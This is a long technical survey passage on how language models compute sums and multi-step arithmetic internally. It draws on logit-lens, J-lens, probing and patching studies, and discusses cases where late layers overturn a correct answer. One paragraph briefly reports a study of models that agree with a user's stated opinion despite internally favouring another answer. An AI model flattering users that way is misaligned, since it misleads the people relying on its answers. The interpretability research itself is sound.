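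The same kind of gap appears in a model that writes one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the 36-layer Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so every state they studied followed only correct digits. Linear probes for the correct digit were near chance up to layer 23 and passed 80% accuracy around layer 24. The lens was of little use until layer 30, then quickly caught up with the probes.

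Wen and colleagues say this proves that, between layers 24 and 29, the digit is stored in directions that don't line up with those of the output tokens. That is plausible but goes beyond the data. The lens could also be failing because later layers add a constant offset, and a tuned lens would help distinguish these explanations.

### When the numbers reach the last position

The state at the last position can't contain the sum until information about both numbers gets there. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested how late that information can arrive without making the model's answers worse.

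They first replaced each token's state, after a certain number of layers, with its average over prompts that had the same token in that place but random numbers elsewhere. The state at "27" then still contains 27 but nothing about the other number, and the state at the last position contains neither. For the next few layers, they let the last position attend to the rest of the prompt, while every other position could attend only to itself. After that, the last position was cut off as well. (All positions kept access to the marker that opens the text, because the model fails without it.)

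Llama-3-8B could still do most sums when its last position received information only at layers 15 and 16, counting from zero. It correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums that it normally gets right, and 85.4% of the two-number sums.

The lower figure for the easier task may come from the wording. Mamidanna and colleagues used three-number prompts, which end in a space, to choose the two layers, but their two-number prompts end in an equals sign. With the wording "The sum of 27 and 15 is", the figure was 100%. It was only 0.5% for a word problem about cookies and 0.1% for a short Python program, so these layouts must need other transfers of information.

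Cutting connections in the otherwise intact model confirmed that the two layers matter. Accuracy dropped sharply on every task when the last position couldn't attend to the rest of the prompt at layer 15, and it dropped on all but two tasks when the same was done at layer 16. Only a few attention heads are involved. With 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers removed, accuracy on three-number sums was still 95.5%. Three of the important heads each attend mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

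In the restricted run, no position can hold the sum before layer 15, because none has information about both numbers. After layer 16, the last position receives nothing more from the prompt. In both the restricted and the ordinary run, the right answer starts to appear reliably among the lens's top three tokens only around layer 24. During the roughly seven layers in between, the last position must be adding the numbers, converting the result into a token, or both.

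Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar order in the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B. At the last position, they replaced one layer's attention output with that layer's output from a prompt that differed in one number or had a minus instead of a plus. The replacements mattered mostly at layers 12 to 19. Swapping in the minus at layer 14 lowered the right answer's probability by more than 30%. But when they read the state with the lens after each attention step, "+" became the clear top token only at layer 37, more than twenty layers after the operator had affected the answer.

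Baeumel and colleagues also found that larger sums appear in later layers. When all the numbers were below 100, the answer emerged from layer 26 and ranked first from about layer 32 to 34. With larger numbers, it emerged between layers 35 and 40, and its rank and probability improved sharply at the last layer.

| Model | Numbers reach the last position | Probe finds the answer | Lens shows the answer |
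|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | Layers 15–16 | From layer 16 | Around layer 24 (top three) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) | Not tested | By layer 19 | Layers 23–31 (first place) |
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers, one digit at a time) | Not tested | Around layer 24 | From layer 30 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (44 layers) | Layers 12–19 | Not tested | Layers 32–34 for small sums, 44 for larger ones (first place) |

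### Adding by rotation

One account of what happens in between is that the model builds the sum as a geometric object and translates it into a token afterwards. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on circles. They model the state at the token for a number $a$ as a matrix times this list:

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

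The whole structure has the name "generalised helix" because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share one position. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 100 gives a rough idea of a number's size.

With this representation, adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 27 is at seven tenths of a turn, or 252 degrees, and 15 is at half a turn, or 180 degrees. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus two tenths of a turn (72 degrees), so the last digit is 2. On the period-100 circle, 97.2 and 54 degrees add up to 151.2 degrees, the angle for 42. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

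To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the states at the first number and inserted the fitted version into a run with a different first number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state. PCA, a standard statistical summary, raised it by 6.13 with as many dimensions as the helix, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no such effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

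They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the answer's logit. They inferred the change of role around layer 19 by separating each MLP's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. Up to layer 18, the effect is mostly indirect, and the MLPs' outputs look more and more like a helix for $a+b$. From layer 19, more of the effect is direct.

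On this account, the sum exists before the lens is likely to show it, because the MLPs that build it mostly don't write to the logits. This may also explain why Gurnee and colleagues could never change Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers by swapping the J-lens directions of number words. If that model also stores numbers mainly on circles, the directions of individual number tokens would contain little of the information it uses to calculate. This is speculative, since nobody seems to have looked for helices in that model.

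GPT-J's mistakes fit the account fairly well. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% are too high by exactly 10. Answers that are 10 too low are not significantly more common in problems that need a carry, which is evidence against failed carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the conversion into logits, which tends to give higher logits to all numbers with the right last digit.

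The account has a gap at its centre, though. Rotation requires products such as those in

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where the MLPs compute them. The results for the sum's helix are also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which they think may use additional methods.

### Adding by many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues argue that models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied Llama-3-8B most closely and report similar results for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-70B. Using activation patching, they found that about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) in the middle and late MLPs are enough for the model to do arithmetic.

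Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, a neuron in layer 24 is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, those include the right answer, 158, and many wrong ones. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of all numbers ending in 8, and a third those of all numbers from 140 to 165. Then 158 is the only number whose logit all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection of neurons a bag of heuristics.

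To test how common such neurons are, they listed the prompts on which each neuron contributes most to the right answer, and compared the list with the prompts that fit a given rule. They counted the neuron as following the rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% follow at least one rule. This standard is fairly lenient, and with enough candidate rules, some neurons will match one by chance. So they also removed the neurons for one rule at a time and compared accuracy on prompts that fit the rule with accuracy on prompts that don't. They conclude that the combined rules account for most of the model's accuracy.

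The two accounts overlap more than the papers' conclusions suggest. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 2 follows a narrow rule and also detects a position on the period-10 circle. Both papers find that a small share of neurons in the MLPs at the last position does most of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues also describe neurons that respond to only one of the numbers and prepare information for later layers, which could help build a helix.

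The two accounts differ in what they imply about the gap between the probe and the lens. If the model rotates helices, it has the sum first and needs more layers to express it. If it relies on many rules, the right number may emerge only as their contributions add up, and no earlier layer need contain a finished sum. A probe could still find the answer early by combining partial clues that the model combines only later.

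### Can the probe do the adding?

A linear probe can add two numbers without any help from the model. Suppose the state at the last position contains the two numbers separately, each along its own line. The probe can then compute $x = a + b$ with its weights and give every candidate sum $s$ the score

$$o_s = 2sx - s^2$$

The score $2cx - c^2$ is largest for the candidate $c$ closest to $x$. For 27 + 15, where $x$ is 42, the scores for 41, 42 and 43 are 1763, 1764 and 1763, so the probe outputs 42. The formula is linear in the state, so ordinary probe training could find it. Detecting a carry is even easier, because the probe only has to check whether the two last digits add up to at least 10.

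In Llama-3-8B, the numbers reach the last position at layers 15 and 16, and the probes for the sum improve sharply around layer 16. The probes might improve because they can now add the numbers themselves, and the model could do its own addition later.

There are two reasons to doubt that the probes do all the adding themselves. The first is that adding this way requires precision. In the example above, an error in $x$ of just over 0.5 is enough to make the probe answer 43. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this kind of addition by fitting a line to GPT-J's number representations after its first layer. The line fitted extremely well ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, where GPT-J itself is right more than 80% of the time. A trained probe could find a more precise direction, so this result makes it less likely that the probes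 do all the adding but doesn't rule it out.

The other reason is that a probe trained on addition also works on other operations. Yan trained a probe to find the hundreds digit of sums and then applied it to multiplication, where it reached more than 80% accuracy at its best layer. A probe that had only learned to add the two inputs should do badly on products, so this one seems to find a result that the model has produced. The paper is inconsistent about the exact figures. They probably come from the late layers, where the digit probes work best, so they are weak evidence about layer 19.

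Some quantities make better tests because a linear probe can't compute them from the two numbers separately. The parity of the sum is one example. Let $p$ and $q$ be the parities of the two numbers, with 1 for even and −1 for odd. The sum is even when $p$ and $q$ are equal. A linear score $up + vq + c$ totals $2c$ over the two cases where they are equal and $2c$ over the two where they differ, so it can't be positive in both equal cases and negative in both unequal ones. If the state held only the two separate parities, no linear probe could find the parity of the sum. Success on parity would therefore be better evidence than success on carries that the model had combined the numbers.

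A probe can also find information that the model doesn't need. Yan's earliest successful probes distinguished sums with the larger number first from sums with the smaller number first, and from a number added to itself. They were nearly perfect by layer 14, even on four-digit numbers after training on two-digit ones. But 45 + 23 and 23 + 45 have the same answer. Some information about both numbers had evidently reached the last position by then, although the experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model can add without receiving any before layer 15. (The two studies used different versions of Llama-3-8B and different prompts.)

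### What the interventions establish

Ordinary activation patching can't settle whether the model computes the sum before it can be read. If we copy the state at the last position after layer 17 from "27 + 15" into "61 + 8", the answer should change to 42 whether that state contains 42 or contains 27 and 15, not yet added.

Kantamneni and Tegmark avoid this problem in GPT-J by inserting a fitted state that depends only on $a+b$. At some layers, this nine-parameter fit restored the right answer's logit better than a 27-dimensional summary of the real state. If the real state had held the two numbers only separately, averaging over all pairs with the same sum would have cancelled most of the circular components, and the fit would have kept little more than the rough size of the sum. This is the best evidence that a model can compute the sum before it starts to raise the answer token's logit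 directly. But the same test gave weaker results in Llama-3.1-8B, and the clearest measurements of the gap come from models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B.

In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues intervened on the carry. They describe what the lower columns contribute as a continuous quantity:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The model makes most of its mistakes when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, as one would expect if it estimated $\Phi$ with a little noise before rounding.

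Wen and colleagues then moved states along the direction from a carry of 1 to a carry of 2. The output changed from 4 to 5, and states with $\Phi$ near 2 needed a smaller push than states further away. The model therefore uses the carry information along this direction. However, they made the change at the final layer, where the lens can already read the digit. Repeating it at layer 24, where the probes first succeed, would show whether the model uses the same information before the lens can read it.

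## When a problem takes several steps, do the intermediate results appear in order?

To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, most people would find 21, double it to get 42, and add 7 to get 49. A language model that answers with its next token has to reach 49 in one pass through its layers. If it follows the same steps, 21 has to be ready at the last position before 42, and 42 before 49. But the model could instead multiply out the brackets to get 8 + 34 + 7, then add those three numbers without computing 21 or 42.

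In the clearest case so far, the intermediate results appear in the order a person would calculate them in, and changing one changes the answer to match. It is much less certain that this is typical. In a smaller model tested on thousands of simpler problems, the logit lens shows the intermediate result only about two thirds of the time.

### 21, then 42, then 49

The clear case comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly, and followed the J-lens ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at the last position. (Their layer numbers are again percentages of the model's depth.)

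None of the three numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the model. They then rose in rank together until around layer 71, where they separated and 21 reached first place. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers.

It is a bit surprising that 49 started to climb long before 42 reached the top. The model may have started on all three steps at once, or it may have worked out only that a number of about this size was coming, which would raise many number tokens together. Tracking an irrelevant number such as 35 would help distinguish these explanations. The late arrival of 49 is also less informative than the order of the other two, because J-lens readings in the last layers collapse towards the output on any task, as Barez and colleagues point out.

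The ranks alone don't show that the model uses these numbers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the J-lens to versions of the open model OLMo 3, treats the readings only as descriptions for this reason. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the order with a form of activation patching. To replace 21 with another value $v$, they computed a difference between two average states at layer $\ell$:

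$$d_\ell = \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{first sum} = v) - \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{first sum} = 21)$$

They added $d_\ell$ to the state at that one layer and checked whether the model now preferred the answer that $v$ implies. They did this for $v$ = 30, 42 and 49. If $v$ is 30, for example, the implied answer is 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71. Replacing 42 changed it around layer 79, and replacing 49 changed it only in the last few layers. These depths closely match the J-lens readings.

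Both ends of each range make sense if the model works in steps. Before 21 reaches the state, the two averages should hardly differ, so adding their difference should do almost nothing. Once the model has doubled 21, changing 21 no longer affects the answer. Averaging over the many pairs that add up to 30 also removes most of what is specific to any one pair, which ordinary patching can't do.

### Swapping the numbers

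The J-lens has worked poorly on numbers in other experiments. Swaps of number words at normal strength failed in all 48 trials described earlier, perhaps because Sonnet 4.5 handles small numbers outside what the J-lens reads or represents them along other directions. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swaps of any kind tended to fail when the original concept's direction was weakly present in the state, and the directions for number words were the weakest.

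In those trials, however, the prompt itself contained the number. Numbers that the model computes along the way seem to behave differently. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same chained sum and swapped J-lens directions in the upper half of its layers, each of these swaps made the implied answer the top prediction:

| Swap | Implied calculation | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
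| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The model gives 133 when 63 replaces 21, and 70 when 63 replaces 42. So the later layers double the number in place of 21 and then add 7, but only add 7 to the number in place of 42. This would be hard to explain if 21 and 42 were by-products of some other calculation, such as 8 + 34 + 7.

Gurnee and colleagues traced which J-lens directions contribute to which later ones and found a direction for "doubled", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The direction for 42 received input from those for 21 and "doubled", but 2 never appeared as a direction of its own. The model seems to combine the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation, doubling, before applying it to 21.

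The trace explains much less about the two additions. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the model must get 21 mostly through computation that the J-lens doesn't show. Swapping 7 raised the probability of the answer implied by the swap, but not enough to make it the top prediction. Most of the influence in the trace passes through parts of the state that have no J-lens label, so the trace is far from a full account of the calculation.

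The model can begin to add 4 and 17 as soon as it has read the 17, several positions before the equals sign. When 21 appears at the last position, an attention head may have copied it from an earlier position. The layer at which a number appears at the last position is therefore only the latest point at which the model could have computed it.

### Results that the model doesn't output

In the chained sum, 49 is both the last result and the next token, so the reading alone doesn't show why it appears last. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem in another example, where they told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence about the crooked painting. In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the rest of the word. Since the model wasn't about to write either number, the lens's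 switch to the next token can't explain why "nine" came before "seven".

The logit lens also showed "nine" before "seven" on this prompt, so the order doesn't depend on how the J-lens works. But Gurnee and colleagues report no patching for this example. By the time the model copies "crookedly", it has read the whole expression and may already have worked out both numbers. In a broader test with other expressions, the final result reached the J-lens's top five at some point in the copied text in 95% of trials. That test didn't track the intermediate results, so we can't tell from it how often they come first.

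The same order appears in questions about facts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Swapping the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked for 70% of 50 such questions. In the successful trials, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the "spider" direction does not simply contain some of "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

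### How often does an intermediate result appear?

A few well-chosen examples can't show how common such steps are. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, tested a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". Each expression had three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators of different precedence, and some had parentheses. The model answered 4,401 of the 8,547 prompts correctly, and the researchers studied only those.

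In 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts (63.6%), the intermediate result, such as 9 in 2 + 3 × 3, ranked first in the logit lens at some layer. This happened between layers 16 and 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. In every case, the number ranked first only after the layer's MLP had acted. This agrees with the studies of single sums, which found that MLPs at the last position do most of the arithmetic.

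The true share could well be lower than 63.6%. The dataset seems to include expressions such as (2 + 3) × 1, where the intermediate result and the answer are both 5. If the researchers counted layers from zero, layer 27 is the last layer and the top token after it is the model's answer, so any intermediate result found there must equal the answer. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a number had to rank first or only among the top ten.

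A useful control for 2 + 3 × 3 would be to check how often the lens shows 5, which the model would need only if it added first. If 5 appeared nearly as often as 9, the lens would mostly be showing that small numbers are likely.

In the other 1,602 prompts, the model may still have computed the intermediate number, but in a form that the unembedding can't decode, as seems to happen with single sums. The number may also have ranked second throughout, behind a digit from the prompt or an early candidate for the answer. Or the model may have reached the answer without any intermediate result, either from memory or by combining many narrow rules. All of these are plausible with numbers this small, and the explanation may well differ between prompts.

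Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the intermediate result, and these already did well after the first layer. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model had done the calculation, because one can approximate a product quite well without multiplying. Suppose $b$ and $c$ are independent and take each value from 1 to 9 equally often. The best linear approximation of their product is

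$$bc \approx 5b + 5c - 25$$

and it accounts for 88% of the variance in the product. For a sum, a linear formula is exact. A probe could therefore score well from the separate digits, as long as it could tell which two numbers to combine. It would be more informative to test whether a probe can identify the exact intermediate result in the 1,602 prompts where the lens doesn't show it.

The researchers also switched off attention in one layer at a time. Without attention in layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the problems wrong, but switching it off in any layer after 19 made little difference. So the last position seems to have also received the third number by about the depth where the intermediate result usually appears. The remaining MLPs can finish the calculation at that position.

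To find out how the model represents which operation comes first, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues swapped some entries between the "+" and "*" vectors. In "2 + 3 * 3", this could change the top answer from 11 to 15, as if the model had added first. But the researchers had selected those entries by how much they raised the wrong answer's logit, so the entries may affect the answer without being where the model normally represents precedence.

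### When the examples add a step

The prompt states every operation in these expressions, but Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task where the model has to infer the second step from examples. After "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the answer that fits the pattern is 7, the ordinary sum plus one. Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, gave the sum plus one in 33% of cases with four examples and 86% with sixteen.

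Ye and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the ordinary answer (6) and the shifted answer (7) in two versions of the sixteen-example prompt, one with shifted sums as examples and one with correct sums. The curves for the two versions began to differ clearly after layer 25. After layer 38, the logit for 6 fell sharply relative to the logit for 7, but only when the examples were shifted.

Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does ordinary addition in early layers and adds one in late layers. The curves support the second claim better than the first. They show that the examples have little visible effect on the two answers before layer 25, but they don't show that the model has already computed the 6 by then.

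To find out how the extra one gets into the answer, the researchers used path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another. They found a mechanism that closely resembles the pair of heads that copies a token:

| | Copying a token | Applying a function |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A B ... A | 1+1=3 ... 3+3= |
| Previous-token head, at the example | Marks B as the token after A | Marks 3 as one more than the expected 2 |
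| Later head, at the end of the prompt | Finds B and raises its logit | Finds the example answers and shifts 6 towards 7 |

At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model prepares to predict 2, but the next token is 3. A previous-token head at the 3 attends back to the equals sign and, according to Ye and colleagues, records the mismatch. At the final equals sign, other heads attend to the answers in the examples, read that record, and add one to the current sum. An ordinary induction head would instead copy an example answer, such as 3 or 5. Ye and colleagues describe copying as learning a constant function, whose output is always the copied token, and call the new mechanism function induction because it learns $f(x) = x + 1$.

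This mechanism should need more depth than copying. In copying, a previous-token head can mark B in an early layer, but here it can record that 3 is one too high only after the state at the equals sign contains the expected 2. The relevant previous-token heads in Gemma-2 are indeed late, in layers 29 to 38. Ye and colleagues list six function induction heads, and the two in layer 39 fit the sharp change after layer 38. But one of the six is in layer 25, before any of the listed previous-token heads, so it must get its information another way.

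Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with those from the prompt with correct sums. The share of shifted answers fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time, which shows that the extra step is separate from the addition. Replacing the outputs of six random heads in the same way changed very little.

Adding the one takes nine heads, three of them weaker than the others. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the 3. One head raised the score of the next number, another raised the scores of all digits above the current one, and others lowered the score of the current number or the one below it. Only the combined effect of all nine amounted to adding one, so the second step is itself a set of partial contributions from different layers. These heads might adjust the scores of several candidate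 answers without needing 6 as a completed intermediate result, although the researchers did not study what the MLPs do with the heads' output.

The same six heads matter for other shifts, such as adding two or moving a multiple-choice answer from A to B. In Llama-2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the heads that Todd and colleagues found for one-step rules are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model uses late heads when a rule applies to a late step. This is plausible, but Llama-2 7B is a poor model for the comparison because it gets only 6% of the shifted sums right.

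Gemma-2 had more trouble when the shift depended on a condition. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, but 60 + 16 is 76, the same as in ordinary arithmetic. The model has to find the ordinary sum, check whether it needs correcting, and correct it if it does. Ye and colleagues gave it 32 examples and 100 problems in which only the last digit needed correcting. It answered 83 of the problems with the ordinary sum.

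### Sequence and parallel work

Results can appear in sequence even when the model computes them in parallel. Suppose separate groups of neurons computed 21, 42 and 49 directly from the numbers in the prompt, and larger results took more layers. The J-lens would then show the same order, but replacing 21 with 63 would leave the answer at 49. In Sonnet 4.5 the answer changes to 133, so parallel computation can't be the whole explanation there. The patching in Opus 4.5 makes a purely parallel computation unlikely in that model too. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did not replace one intermediate result with another in Llama-3.2-3B, so we don't know whether that model uses the 9 that the lens shows for 2 + 3 × 3.

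Models of the same kind can differ in whether their intermediate results are readable. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines small models that work through a problem in a series of hidden steps, using vectors instead of written words. On a task with three dependent steps, the intermediate results became readable in order in most training runs, and patching supported that order. In some runs, only the final result became readable during the hidden steps. Because this study tracks results across hidden steps, not across the layers of a single pass, it shows only that such a task doesn't always produce a readable chain.

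The chained sum probably also involves some parallel work. The model can form "doubled" from "* 2" while still computing 21, because neither depends on the other. Only steps that need an earlier result have to wait for it. In Opus 4.5, 21 first reaches the top rank with less than a third of the layers left, and 42 takes about another 8% of the depth. If each further step took as long, only about three steps would fit after 21. To solve a much longer chain in one pass, the model would have to start earlier, use fewer layers per step or find a shortcut.

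## Can the right answer lead in a middle layer and then be lost?

In the chained sum, the right answer reaches first place near the output and stays there. On some other prompts, the logit lens ranks the right answer first in a middle layer, but a wrong one then overtakes it. The best evidence that models really lose answers this way comes from prompts whose examples have wrong labels. In other cases, the late layers may only lower the probability of an answer the model still gives, or the lens may wrongly rank the right answer first in the middle layer.

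### Examples with wrong labels

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) was the first systematic study of such losses. It used fourteen datasets in which a model has to classify a text, for instance as positive or negative, after seeing up to 40 labelled examples. The labels were all correct in one set of prompts and consistently wrong in another, so that every positive example was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive".

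With 40 examples, the wrong labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points. On tasks with more than two labels, the model gave the swapped label about twice as often as it did without examples, so it was following the pattern, not just getting confused. (As a prediction of the next token, the swapped label is arguably the better answer. "Right" here means true of the text.)

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. On tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its median over the dataset. Under this rule, a bias towards "positive" on every text doesn't raise the measured accuracy.

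Up to a certain layer, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the prompt were right or wrong. After that layer, it rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Halawi and colleagues saw the same pattern in all eleven models they tested. They call the late decline "overthinking".

If the right answer leads in the middle, stopping there should help. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, with all the layers and with the late ones removed:

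| Model | Layers kept | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, stopped early | Right labels, full model | Right labels, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than the noise. Even in GPT-J, stopping early recovers just over a third of the points lost to the wrong labels. But the effect is more consistent across datasets than these averages show. In Llama2-7B, stopping after layer 19 beat the full model on all fourteen datasets.

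### The heads that copy the wrong label

Removing only the late attention heads from GPT-J gave 47.6% with wrong labels, almost the same as removing whole layers, while removing only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy labels from the examples. They scored each head by

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

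where $a_i$ is the head's attention from the new text to the label of example $i$, and $m$ is the number of labels. In a toy task that labels vegetables as "sport", a high-scoring head at "beet" attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and so picks up "sport".

Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. Over the fourteen datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9%, while accuracy with right labels fell only slightly. Removing five random heads made little difference. The researchers call the five heads false induction heads because, on the toy task, they raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so the result on the real datasets is unlikely to come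 from overfitting.

Most of the gap remained, possibly because other components also copy labels, or because setting the heads' outputs to zero gives later layers states unlike those they normally receive. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the outputs with their averages instead.

When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset, the middle layers no longer did better than chance. The right answer's early lead therefore seems to depend on what the label words mean. The model can connect a cheerful review with "positive" without any examples, and the late heads then bring in the labels from the prompt.

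Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and found overthinking in more models, including BLOOM-560M, so the result is not specific to the logit lens. It is less clear whether it holds for other kinds of misleading prompt. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the logit lens on prompts that tempt a model to agree with the user's opinion. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between agreeing and not agreeing was largest at the final layer, and there was no separate point in the middle where one answer replaced another.

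Removing the heads may also harm abilities that these classification tasks don't test. Ye and colleagues warn that heads of this kind help with useful tasks such as solving ciphers and adding in base 8.

### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* claims that models often work out how many times a letter occurs in a word and then suppress the count in the last layers. The study covers base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right count is 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so a random guess is right a third of the time, and the models did little better. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama gave the three counts about equally often.

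Linear probes did much better than the models. At the word's last token, they found the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even for words they had not been trained on, and whether or not the model answered correctly. But at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information apparently never reaches that position, which is a different failure from losing an answer that has arrived.

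The study uses two measures of how the right count fares against its rivals:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{right}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\text{wrong 1}} + z_{\text{wrong 2}}), \qquad \Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{right count})$$

The researchers used the logit difference $\Delta$ to measure the effect of interventions, and plotted the probability gap $\Delta_p$ to follow the counts through the layers. This gap grows towards the output. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer adds about 4 percentage points to the gap, the last layer's attention adds 9, and its MLP adds 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late increase comes from the last MLP, which adds about 7.5 points. The larger and instruction-tuned models show much the same pattern.

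This is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. The plot covers about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong, so the gap must be positive at the final layer. The gap can also grow while the right count becomes more probable. For example, if the right count rises from 0.05 to 0.20 while the wrong answer "1" rises from 0.05 to 0.50, the gap grows from 0 to 0.30. If the right count had led at some middle layer, the gap would be negative there, and the paper describes no such lead.

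The researchers also used activation patching. They started from prompts on which the model favoured the right count, changed the word or the letter, and then put one component's original output into the changed run. The share of the original preference that this restores is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

No attention layer stood out as delivering the count, and many layers had positive effects of under 5%. One head in Qwen2.5-3B, which the paper places in the last layer, had a share of about −10% to −15%. The negative share means that the head's original output works against the right count.

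At least one late component seems to lower the right count's score. But the researchers did not test whether removing the suppressing components from the failed runs would restore the right count. Without that test, we can't tell whether suppression causes the errors or whether a model that outputs "1" for nearly everything never used the count at all.

### A head that suppresses copying

A component that lowers the right answer's score on one task may be useful on ordinary text. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two late heads that lowered the copied word's score in Ortu and colleagues' prompts. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

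The head works almost like an induction head with the sign reversed. When earlier layers predict "love", the state at "and" contains a vector close to the unembedding row for "love". The head computes its query from this state, so it attends to the earlier occurrence of "love" and writes a vector that lowers the word's logit. If the predicted token isn't in the context, the head has no earlier occurrence to attend to.

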